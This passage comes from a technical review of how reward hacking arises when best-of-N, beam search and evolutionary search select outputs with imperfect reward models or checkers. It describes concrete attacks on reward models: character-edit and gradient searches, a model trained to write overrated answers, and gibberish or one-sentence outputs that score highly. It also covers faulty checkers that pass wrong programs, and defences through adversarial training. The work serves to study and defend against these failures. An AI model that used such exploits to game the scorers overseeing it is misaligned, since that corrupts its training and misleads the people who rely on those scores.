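Best-of-N can also select actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the model proposes N short movements, and a physics simulator predicts the outcome of each. The score gives equal weight to progress and safety. The robot carries out the highest-scoring movement for five control steps, and then the search starts again. A 200-step episode can therefore contain 40 searches, or 3,000 queries at N = 75.

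The researchers added errors only to the simulator used for prediction. One version placed objects about 10 centimetres from their true positions, and in two others the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran each of 60 tasks ten times.

Across all tasks and all three kinds of simulator error, raising N from 1 to 75 increased the share of episodes the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and reduced safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an error-free simulator, the same search reached 49.8% safe completions and 4.5% violations. Search with the inaccurate simulators therefore achieved about half of the gain in safe completions but only a fifth of the reduction in violations.

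Some individual tasks went much worse:

| Task | Simulator error | N | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks near people | Arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Easiest tasks with obstacles | Arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda | Wrong positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana | Arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

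Khattar and colleagues selected these cases because they show the effect clearly. The soda and banana results come from ten episodes at each N, so the fall from 50% to 10% is a drop from five successes to one. Selecting the most striking of 60 tasks also tends to exaggerate the effect (the winner's curse), so the true losses are probably smaller than those in the table. Performance on the obstacle tasks partly recovered at N = 75, which also suggests a lot of noise.

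Their analysis of saved decisions is stronger evidence, since it covers 40 tasks and reuses the same candidates for every N. They discarded every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose the remaining one with the most progress, so any unsafe choice was the simulator's mistake. With wrong object positions, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75, because a larger set of candidates more often contained a dangerous movement that the simulator predicted to be safe and productive.

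Softer selection, which sometimes takes a candidate with a slightly lower score, helped moderately at N = 75. Safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too responsive. It rose by only 1.3 points when the positions were wrong. The best degree of softness differed between the errors, so a developer would need to know something about the simulator's mistakes to choose it. Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the relative weight of safety and progress. This reversed the decline in the tasks near people but made both measures worse across the tasks with a weak arm.

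### Checkers that accept wrong programs

A system with a checker can keep sampling until an answer passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this approach on two collections of short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether a program was correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

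The result of such a search follows a simple formula. Let c be the probability that a sample is correct and passes, and w the probability that it is wrong and passes. If the system returns one of the passing answers at random, or nothing if none passes, it returns a correct answer with probability

c / (c + w) · (1 − (1 − c − w)^N)

Iyengar (2026) proves this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* as a special case of a formula for several base models. The first factor is the share of passing answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The success rate therefore never falls as N grows, though it can level off below 100%.

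Stroebl and colleagues nevertheless found that scores can fall as the number of attempts grows, because they counted a wrong program as worse than no program. Each correct program earned 1 point, and each wrong one that passed the tests received a penalty of between 0 and 8 points. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most 5 for all four models they tested from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

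Differences between tasks explain this. For example, a set of 100 tasks might contain 80 easy tasks, on which 50% of samples are correct and 1% are wrong but pass, and 20 hard tasks, on which 1% are correct and 4% are wrong but pass. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks have each outcome.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Wrong program | No program | Points if a wrong program costs 4 |
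|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | 1.6 | 58.2 | 33.8 |
| 4 | 74.7 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 56.9 |
| 10 | 80.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 48.0 |
| 100 | 82.4 | 17.5 | 0.1 | 12.5 |

After ten attempts, the system has solved nearly all the easy tasks. Further attempts go to the hard tasks, where four out of five passing programs are wrong. These attempts slightly increase the number of correct programs but more than double the number of wrong ones. Stroebl and colleagues found that most tasks in their benchmarks were either easy or hard.

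They also found that more attempts can't always make up for a weaker model. Programs that pass the original tests are more often wrong when a weaker model wrote them. If enough of these programs are wrong, the weaker model stays less accurate than a single attempt by a stronger one, however many attempts it gets.

Iyengar reports that wrong programs from stronger models pass more often. The original tests of one collection accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna 7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both this and the previous finding can be true, because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while the previous finding concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and all correct programs pass. Then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3%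 of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

### More checking or more samples

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can draw more answers or check each one more carefully. Iyengar compared these options on public data with real checkers, including eight language models that judged whether an answer was correct. Taking a majority vote of nine judgements instead of using one raised the success rate on graduate-level science questions by 1.2 points at N = 4 and 4.8 points at N = 64. It barely changed the success rate on competition mathematics.

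The judges often made the same errors on mathematics. For a third of all wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer as correct, so a majority vote often did too. This overlap agrees with Gleave's point that trained models share errors, and it limits how much a developer can gain by adding similar judges.

Checking can hurt at small budgets. When a coding agent that repaired real software had only one attempt, a judge that rejected patches below a fixed score lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. Iyengar proposes using a small set of tasks with known answers to choose the number of samples and checks. On new tasks, the best version of this method in each setting came within 0.65 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points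 in at least one setting.

A checker is especially weak when it shares the base model's false belief. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a misleading sentence to programming tasks, such as one implying that the input list is always sorted. A language model then wrote 64 programs, and tests that a model had written from the same misleading description selected the winner. Across eleven combinations of model and benchmark, the misleading sentence lowered the share of correct winners by 4.4 to 13.8 percentage points.

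The selected programs were still better than the first sample in all eleven cases. But the tests rarely included the unsorted lists that would have exposed the mistake. In the setting where He and colleagues compared remedies, drawing more programs and selecting with the same tests lowered the result by 0.4 points. A separate robustness check that did not rely on the false sentence raised it by up to 5.4 points. These experiments keep N at 64 when they compare prompts, so they don't show the N at which accuracy would peak.

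### Why some curves fall and many do not

With a pass-or-fail checker, an extra sample matters only if no earlier sample has passed, in which case it may supply a correct answer or a wrong one. With a reward model, an extra sample can also replace a good answer with a bad one that scores higher. As the number of samples grows, performance with a checker therefore usually levels off, and it falls only if a wrong answer counts as worse than no answer. Performance with a reward model can fall even when answers are graded only as right or wrong.

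Whether drawing more samples makes the selected answers worse depends on which answers replace the earlier winners. Gui and colleagues found that the highest-scoring answers were correct more often than average in 59 of 65 pairings, so top scores did not generally go to bad answers. Wachi and colleagues turned a rise in unsafe answers into a fall by replacing only the reward model. The early falls in quality that Gao and colleagues found came from much smaller and weaker reward models, some with only a few million parameters, and from searches that went far beyond 256 samples.

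The robot's pooled results improved even though some tasks apparently got worse, and Eurus helped with one base model's programs but harmed another's. A flat average curve may therefore combine gains on most prompts with losses on a few, and a developer who looks only at the average would raise N for every prompt.

### What a few hundred samples cannot show

If one answer in 10,000 is bad and scores higher than every good answer, best-of-N selects a bad answer in most searches at N = 10,000 but in only 2.5% of them at N = 256. The estimated drops in the math control had margins of error of roughly one to three points, so an effect as small as the one at N = 256 would mostly be indistinguishable from noise.

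The answers in the pool contain more information than the curve does. With 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems, the pool has 128,000 answers, and about 13 would have this error. An experimenter who read the highest-scoring wrong answers could find them and perhaps recognise a pattern. But if the error is common on a few prompts and absent from the rest, a sample of 500 prompts may miss it.

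A larger search also tests the judge that supplies the true reward. If hidden tests miss the same faults as the original tests, or a safety classifier misses the same harmful outputs as the filter, the experiment will count bad selected samples as good. Stroebl and colleagues note that any such gap in their hidden tests would mean the real problem is bigger than they measured.

Extrapolating from small sample budgets has worked better when a checker tests the answers than when a score ranks them. Iyengar used 8 to 64 samples per task to predict success with public programming tests at budgets of up to 8,192 samples. The average error was about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a simple power law. When the system instead took the coding agent's highest-scoring patch, Iyengar's method had an average error of 3.3 points, twice that of the power law, even though it predicted results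 for at most 16 attempts.

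## Deliberate attacks on reward models and training against them

An attacker can search for reward model errors too rare to appear in a few hundred samples, either by editing an answer until its score rises or by training a model to write overrated answers. Such attacks reveal errors whether or not blind sampling would find them. Developers can then train the reward model on the successful attacks, a defence called adversarial training.

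### Editing a bad answer until it wins

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked a reward model with 3 billion parameters, along with two kinds of model used in search engines. Each test prompt came with one good answer and three rejected ones. The attack edited a rejected answer until it outscored the good one:

1. Make 16 edited variants of each of the 16 best versions so far, which gives 256 candidates.
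2. Score the candidates and keep the best 16, of which up to 8 may be versions from the previous step.
3. Stop when a version outscores the good answer, or after 512 steps.

The researchers tried three kinds of edit. The simplest inserts, deletes or swaps characters, or duplicates, deletes or swaps words. The second uses the reward model's gradient to choose replacement tokens that are predicted to raise the score, so the attacker needs the model's weights. The third uses a second language model to propose words that fit the context, which makes the result easier to read.

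Character and word edits succeeded 93.3% of the time and took 97.9 steps on average, or roughly 25,000 scored candidates. This average counts every failed attack as 512 steps. Successful attacks alone averaged about 68 steps, or 17,000 candidates. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded 95.3% of the time in an average of 93.8 steps, so access to the weights gave the attacker little advantage. Swaps proposed by a language model succeeded 99.3% of the time in an average of 48.6 steps.

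Tamber and colleagues removed every prompt on which any of the compared models already scored a rejected answer above the good one, then drew 100 test prompts from the rest. This ensures that every success comes from the edits, but it also removes the errors that matter most for best-of-N. The reward model's accuracy on the full benchmark was only 65.3%, so it misranked answers on many prompts without any attack.

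Dozens of character edits turn an answer into text that a base model would almost never write, so best-of-N would almost never return it. The figure of 25,000 candidates therefore does not mean that best-of-N would fail at N = 25,000. The success rates assume that a rejected answer is still worse than the good one after editing. This is safe for scrambled text but less certain for swaps that read naturally.

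### Training on the edits

For adversarial training, Tamber and colleagues made a single edit to each answer in the training data and added a penalty whenever the edited version scored higher than the original:

penalty = w · max(0, score(edited) − score(original))²

The weight w sets the strength of the training. The researchers used this penalty for character and word edits, gradient-guided swaps, and inserted sentences. A fourth method, projected gradient descent, slightly shifts the numbers that represent each token in the direction that increases the training loss, and also trains on the shifted version. A fifth method trains the reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. The combined training used every method except paraphrasing.

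The table gives attack success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks again count as 512 steps. The last column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer raised its score.

| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
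| Character and word edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Shifted token representations | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

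After combined training, character and word edits succeeded 62.7% of the time, and the average number of steps rose to 276. Much of that rise comes from counting each failed attack as 512 steps. Successful attacks took about 136 steps on average, twice as many as before.

Language-model swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time. This is probably because character edits and gradient-guided swaps both produce broken text, so a reward model that learns to penalize broken text resists both, but not edits that read naturally. Only training on inserted sentences came close to eliminating the reward model's vulnerability to them.

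Training against one attack can make another more effective, as happened with rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. Training on inserted sentences raised the success rate of character and word edits from 94.2% to 96.2%, and training on character and word edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%.

Stronger training helped more. At the highest strength tested, training on gradient-guided swaps alone reduced the attack success rate to 30.3% for character and word edits, 42.0% for gradient-guided swaps and 89.7% for language-model swaps. All three rates are lower than those from the combined training in the table, which used medium strength. The reward model's accuracy on the unedited benchmark barely changed, falling from 65.3% to 64.6%.

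A larger reward model isn't necessarily harder to attack. Tamber and colleagues also tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong family of reward models that, as far as they knew, was developed without adversarial training. Character and word edits succeeded on 86.0% of attempts against the model with 1 billion parameters, 57.3% against the one with 3 billion and 84.0% against the one with 8 billion. The success rate against the 3-billion-parameter model was slightly lower than against the model with combined adversarial training.

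### Why weak attacks make a defence look strong

A low attack success rate may only mean that the attacker stopped too early. In an appendix, Tamber and colleagues show this with a retriever, a model that finds relevant documents for a search query. They used two attack budgets to test it against character and word edits, both before and after strong training on such edits.

| Largest number of scored candidates | Before training | After training |
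|---|---|---|
| 8,192 (128 steps of 64) | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 131,072 (512 steps of 256) | 99.7% | 78.0% |

The training seems to prevent 87% of the successful attacks with the smaller budget, but it prevents only 22% with 16 times as many candidates. After the training, finding errors took more candidates, but most of the errors remained. The 62.7% for the reward model was also measured at only one budget, and a longer search would probably raise it.

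A defence that only delays an attack can still be useful for best-of-N, because the developer chooses how many samples to draw. If the defence moves the first harmful error from 1,000 samples to 10,000, a system that never draws more than 500 is safer. But to rely on this, developers would need to know how many more blind samples it takes to reach a harmful error with the defence in place, and an edit search does not measure that.

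### A model trained to write overrated answers

The edit attacks start from an existing answer. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a language model to write complete answers that a target reward model overrates. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to recognise overrated answers. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's score, the attacking model receives

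R₁ − λ · R₂

as its reward, provided that R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the prompt. Otherwise it receives R₁ minus a large constant. Since λ was around 10, the attacker gained most from answers that the second model considered terrible and the target still considered better than average.

The researchers attacked three of the best reward models available at the time. Human judges compared 50 answer pairs per method, without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the judges preferred the answer with the lower score.

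| Target | Adv-RM | Ordinary training, continued too long | Textfooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The middle column is the closest to an unintended attack. For it, Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model only to maximise the target's score, and continued for three times the training length that gave the best results. The resulting answers were often good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. Searching only for a high score therefore found far fewer bad answers than searching for answers that were both overrated and bad. This supports the objection that best-of-N selects for real quality as much as for error.

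Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. These attacks transferred weakly from the Skywork model to the others and not at all between the two Nemotron models. But this is weak evidence that the models don't share errors, because Adv-RM searches for answers on which two reward models disagree. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss an answer that both overrate.

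Disagreement was informative only for unusual answers. In a test judged by a large reward model, the correlation between disagreement and true reward was −0.70 for the attacker's answers but −0.05 for ordinary ones. Best-of-N mostly chooses among ordinary answers, where disagreement is a poor guide to quality.

The language model used as a judge, Llama 405B, can be fooled as well. It counted only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron as successful, while humans counted 83%.

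*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) introduces TOMPA, a purely score-based attack that needs no second reward model. It trains an attacker with reinforcement learning, using only the target reward model's score. The high-scoring text it finds isn't recognisable language, so it is even further from what a base model would write.

### Repairing the reward model

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each overrated answer with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and marked the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, Adv-RM no longer found successful attacks. Adding many more pairs worsened the language models later trained with the reward model, perhaps because the overrated answers were too similar to one another.

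*HARVE* (2026) proposes a cheaper repair that leaves most of the reward model unchanged. A typical reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers h, and its last layer computes the score as the product w · h. HARVE takes training pairs in which the reward model preferred the bad answer and estimates the directions in h that are associated with these mistakes. For a single direction u of length 1, the edit is

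new w = w − (w · u) u

Moving h along u then no longer changes the score. The cost is that any real difference in quality along u also stops counting.

The benchmark that comes with HARVE contains 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and one that exploits a reward model. The exploits include invented authorities, missing steps in an argument, excessive agreement with the user, answers to a slightly different question, and polished writing that hides errors. A base model can produce all of these without an attacker, so they are closer than gibberish to what best-of-N would find.

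### What adversarial training did for reinforcement learning

A language model trained by reinforcement learning kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps with an Adv-RM reward model as with an ordinary one. In the researchers' simulated setting, its peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The whole Adv-RM process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

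Tamber and colleagues found a smaller but statistically significant benefit. They trained two 8-billion-parameter language models, one with the combined reward model and one with the ordinary one, and had Gemini 3 Flash compare their answers. With the stronger of two KL penalties, the model trained with the combined reward model won 46.1% of comparisons and lost 39.9%. With the weaker penalty, it won 46.3% and lost 42.6%. It also tended to stay closer to its starting model.

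These results may not carry over to best-of-N sampling, because it doesn't train the base model to produce the strange text that adversarially trained reward models score lower. If no sample contains such text, the lower scores don't change which sample is selected.

### Rewording without a search

Some changes to prompts and answers lower a reward model's accuracy without any search for inputs that fool it. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 fixed transformations to the prompts and answers of an existing benchmark, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. None of these transformations should change which of two answers is better, but all ten reward models tested became less accurate, and on some transformations they did worse than guessing.

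One of the clearest cases involved a mathematics benchmark in which every correct solution put its result in a box and every wrong one put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original accuracy evidently came from recognising the format.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For an answer y with human rating s and a paraphrase y′, the loss was

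(score(y) − s)² + 10 · (score(y) − score(y′))²

Across all the transformations, the average drop in accuracy on ordinary conversations shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points, and the benefit extended beyond paraphrases. However, accuracy on the unchanged conversations fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. On safety questions, the new reward model was less accurate than the ordinary one even after the transformations (73.1% versus 75.3%).

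This seems to contradict Tamber and colleagues, who found that paraphrase training hardly helped. But the two groups trained different reward models and measured different things. A fixed transformation is applied once, without using the reward model's score, while the edit attack tries thousands of versions and keeps the most overrated one. Training can therefore make a reward model more reliable on typical rewordings while leaving the worst rewording almost as easy to find.

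### Attacks on step-by-step reward models

Process reward models score each step of a solution, which should make it harder for a wrong solution to pass as a good one. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues tested this on mathematics in *Reward Under Attack* (2026), following a 2025 workshop paper by Bamba and several of the same researchers. They studied the Skywork-o1-Open-PRM family, which estimates the chance of success at each step, with the last estimate serving as the solution's score. They also studied Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for wrong steps, so a solution's score is its lowest step score.

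Most changes of style had little effect on the scores from both kinds of reward model, but errors in logic did not lower the scores consistently. When the researchers inserted a false assumption into a solution, the Qwen model's score for the solution fell by 0.78 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's score fell by only 0.15.

The researchers next used gradients to find 100 tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimised the tokens on eight solutions and tested them on eight new ones:

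| Process reward model | Score without the tokens | Score with the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The successful tokens were mostly formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The attack barely worked on the larger Skywork model and failed on the Qwen model. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that scoring a solution by its weakest step protects the Qwen model, because raising the score of one step tends to lower the score of another.

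Reinforcement learning gave the opposite result for the Qwen model. The researchers trained a small language model on competition problems using only the process reward model's scores as the reward. With Qwen as the reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the language model wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no wrong step, so its weakest step scores well. With the small Skywork reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

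Nobody told the language model to attack anything, so this is a clear case of optimisation producing an attack without intent. The low accuracy is weaker evidence, because the language model could solve hardly any of these problems to begin with. The exploit is also much simpler than 100 optimised tokens. Best-of-N could find it too if a base model sometimes stops after its opening sentence.

Tiwari and colleagues estimated how much of the Skywork gain on new problems came from style. The score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording the solutions without changing the mathematics lowered it to 0.472. About 43% of the gain therefore depended on wording.

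### Checkers with deliberate faults

Checkers can contain ordinary programming mistakes. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) looked for them by fuzzing, or testing software with many generated inputs designed to cause errors. Ray wrote pairs of checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls (structured requests from a language model to another program), and deliberately made one checker in each pair faulty. For example, the faulty mathematics checker accepted any answer whose first number was correct, even if the final result was wrong.

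The faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong answers in mathematics, 87% in tool calls and 56% in code. The stricter versions accepted none of the same wrong answers. Ray then ran 100 searches each for mathematics and tool calls, drawing from a fixed pool of answer templates. Within two queries, 94 of the mathematics searches and 98 of the tool-call searches had found an exploit, and all of them had within four.

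These counts mainly reflect how Ray built the test. If the queries were independent draws, finding an exploit within two queries 94% of the time would mean that about three quarters of the draws were exploits. A base model that mostly tries to solve the problem would produce exploits much less often.

An adaptive version of the test shows how search can work when the faulty checker returns only pass or fail. The search kept wrong answers that the checker had accepted and made new variants of them. After one round, every case in the set was an exploit, up from about half at the start for mathematics and code. Like the Boundary Attack on images, the search began from inputs that already fooled the target.

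Ray also tested existing software. Math-verify, an open-source checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, but in all ten the correct value appeared in the text without the final-answer format that Ray's rules required. Whether accepting them is an error depends on the task. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 but could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, while math-verify could read 90.

Small corrections removed most of the deliberate faults. Requiring a marked final answer reduced the share of wrong mathematics answers that were accepted from 83% to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero. For code, refusing printed text as a result and adding hidden tests were enough. Unlike a reward model's errors, such faults have a definite cause that a programmer can find and fix.

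### Testing the repaired reward models with best-of-N

No published experiment seems to have tested an adversarially trained reward model with best-of-N sampling at several values of N. The closest tests used only one value or a different kind of training.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, trained a reward model on its own mistakes. To find answers it overrated, they used a language model trained on reversed preferences, so it tended to write bad answers. At each token, the search took the most probable continuations and chose the one with the best combination of reward score and probability. Including probability keeps the text fluent, so these errors should be closer to what ordinary sampling produces than the edited answers are. With N = 16, the only value tested, the repaired reward model selected answers that were about as good as before or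 slightly better.

Wu and colleagues tested their paraphrase-trained reward model using best-of-N sampling with N = 64. A language model judge generally preferred the answers this reward model selected to those an ordinary one selected. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the training changed the N at which further sampling starts to make the selected answers worse.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, did compare several budgets. They did not train their reward model, Crome, on attacks. Instead, a language model rewrote answers to make one important quality, such as factual accuracy, better or worse, and Crome learned to prefer the better version. It also learned to score two answers equally when neither had anything to do with the question.

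The researchers ran best-of-N on 2,985 prompts with Crome and with an ordinary reward model, and GPT-4 compared the two winners:

| N | Crome better | Ordinary better | Tie | Crome's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome's lead grew from 14 to 23 percentage points, which Srivastava and colleagues take as a sign of robustness to rare misleading features. But Crome kept winning about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties. Its lead grew because ties became rarer, presumably because two reward models are less likely to choose the same answer from a larger set. These results also can't show a fall in true reward, since no answer chosen at N = 32 was compared with one chosen at N = 4.

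A direct test would take relatively few resources. Developers could draw one large pool of answers per prompt, have an independent judge rate them, and score them with the reward model before and after adversarial training. The formula that Gui and colleagues used for fixed pools would then give both curves for every N up to the size of the pool.

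## Tree search and evolutionary search against an imperfect scorer

Best-of-N uses scores only to pick the final answer, while adaptive search also uses them to decide what the base model writes next. If the answers that the scorer overrates share features, adaptive search should find them sooner than best-of-N does.

### How scores feed back into the search

Beam search builds an answer one step at a time, where a step might be a line of a mathematical solution. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, used this version with a process reward model:

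1. Sample N possible first steps from the base model.
2. Score them and keep the best N/M.
3. Sample M continuations of each step kept, which brings the number of partial answers back to N.
4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until the answers are complete or the search has run 40 rounds.

Beam search is one kind of tree search, in which partial answers branch into several continuations. In lookahead search, the base model writes a few more steps before the scorer rates a partial answer. Monte Carlo tree search has the base model finish the answer, then uses the finished answer's score to rate the steps leading up to it.

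Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is under the base model, but the gains from repeated selection multiply. A search that keeps the best of K continuations at each of T steps uses K · T queries and can make an answer up to K^T times as likely. With K = 4 and T = 5, 20 queries can make an answer up to 1,024 times as likely. In the earlier example of an exploit with five features, best-of-100 would succeed 0.1% of the time. Keeping the best of 20 continuations at each of five steps also uses 100 queries, but would succeed 52% of the time if each step can add one feature. The search can make good answers more likely in the same way if the scores of partial answers are reliable.

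Evolutionary search rewrites complete answers, usually programs. An evaluator runs each program and scores it. The system picks some of the better programs and asks a language model to improve them, showing it their code and often other earlier attempts. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works this way. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used it to evolve programs that themselves search for a mathematical object within a time limit, such as 100 seconds. One call to the language model can then lead to millions of candidate objects, so counting programs greatly underestimates how much the system searches.

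### Beam search on mathematics problems

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 competition problems, using a PaLM 2 model and up to 256 answers per problem. Beam search did much better than best-of-N at small budgets but often did worse at large ones. Some of the answers it found ended in repetitive steps that added no information, and others had only one or two steps.

The outcome depended on problem difficulty. On the easiest two of five levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose towards 256 answers, but best-of-N did not. Beam search stayed ahead of best-of-N on the third and fourth levels, and no method made much progress on the hardest. Snell and colleagues suggest that the reward model already judges most answers to easy problems correctly, so further optimisation mainly amplifies its mistakes. On harder problems, the base model rarely produces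 a correct answer without guidance.

These budgets are measured in answers rather than scorer queries. Beam search with 256 partial answers queries the scorer 256 times per round, or 2,560 times for a ten-step solution, while best-of-256 queries it only once for each of its 256 complete answers. With the same number of queries, best-of-N could have drawn many more answers.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found earlier crossing points with a different measure. They compared beam search with repeated sampling by coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. On school-level word problems, beam search with a process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution, but had fallen behind by 16 solutions. On competition problems, beam search with an outcome value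 model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer, fell behind at four solutions. That search scored 32 partial solutions per step, so a ten-step solution would take 320 queries.

The table gives the lead of beam search in coverage on the competition problems, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the base model.

| Difficulty | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
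|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues had the base model finish each partial solution several times and checked whether any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the outcome value model, the search had at some point discarded every partial solution that could still succeed. Selecting partial solutions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, kept a promising one more often.

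The loss is largest on hard problems, where Snell and colleagues mostly found a benefit. The choice of measure probably explains part of the disagreement. Repeated sampling may eventually produce a correct solution to a hard problem, which counts towards coverage even if the reward model would never select it. A system that has to return one answer can't use all of that coverage.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared the answers each method returned on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 was right 72.7% of the time, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. With this base model and process reward model, tree search's advantage over best-of-N had therefore disappeared by N = 8.

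The scores of unfinished solutions were less reliable. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search has to use these early scores to choose which solutions to continue, while best-of-N can ignore them. Attacks on image classifiers don't have this problem, because every query scores a complete image.

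Feedback produces high proxy scores. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) estimates how high the best continuations of a partial answer are likely to score and spends more computation on the most promising ones. This method reached higher reward model scores than best-of-N with the same amount of computation. The mathematics experiments suggest such gains may not carry over to true reward.

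### A formula for the useful number of candidates

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derived a limit on how many candidates a beam search should compare at each step. Let Δ be the difference in true quality between a correct and a wrong candidate, and σ the standard deviation of the scorer's errors. The limit is

1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) )

This gives a limit of about 8 candidates if Δ is twice σ, and 91 if Δ is three times σ. Dalal and colleagues expect search beyond that limit to do harm.

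The derivation assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however large the pool. But independent sampling also adds correct candidates as the pool grows, and if all errors are normal with equal spread, a larger pool then never lowers the expected true reward. The formula is better read as the point at which the highest-scoring wrong candidate scores as high as a single correct one.

In the experiments, the results depended heavily on the scorer. With 16 candidates per step, a process reward model raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.2% to 65.4% and that of Mistral 7B from 42.3% to 51.2%, compared with no search. When the researchers instead scored steps by how predictable the text was to the model that generated it, accuracy fell by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. This drop suggests that selecting for predictable text consistently misdirected the search.

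### Evolutionary search at equal cost

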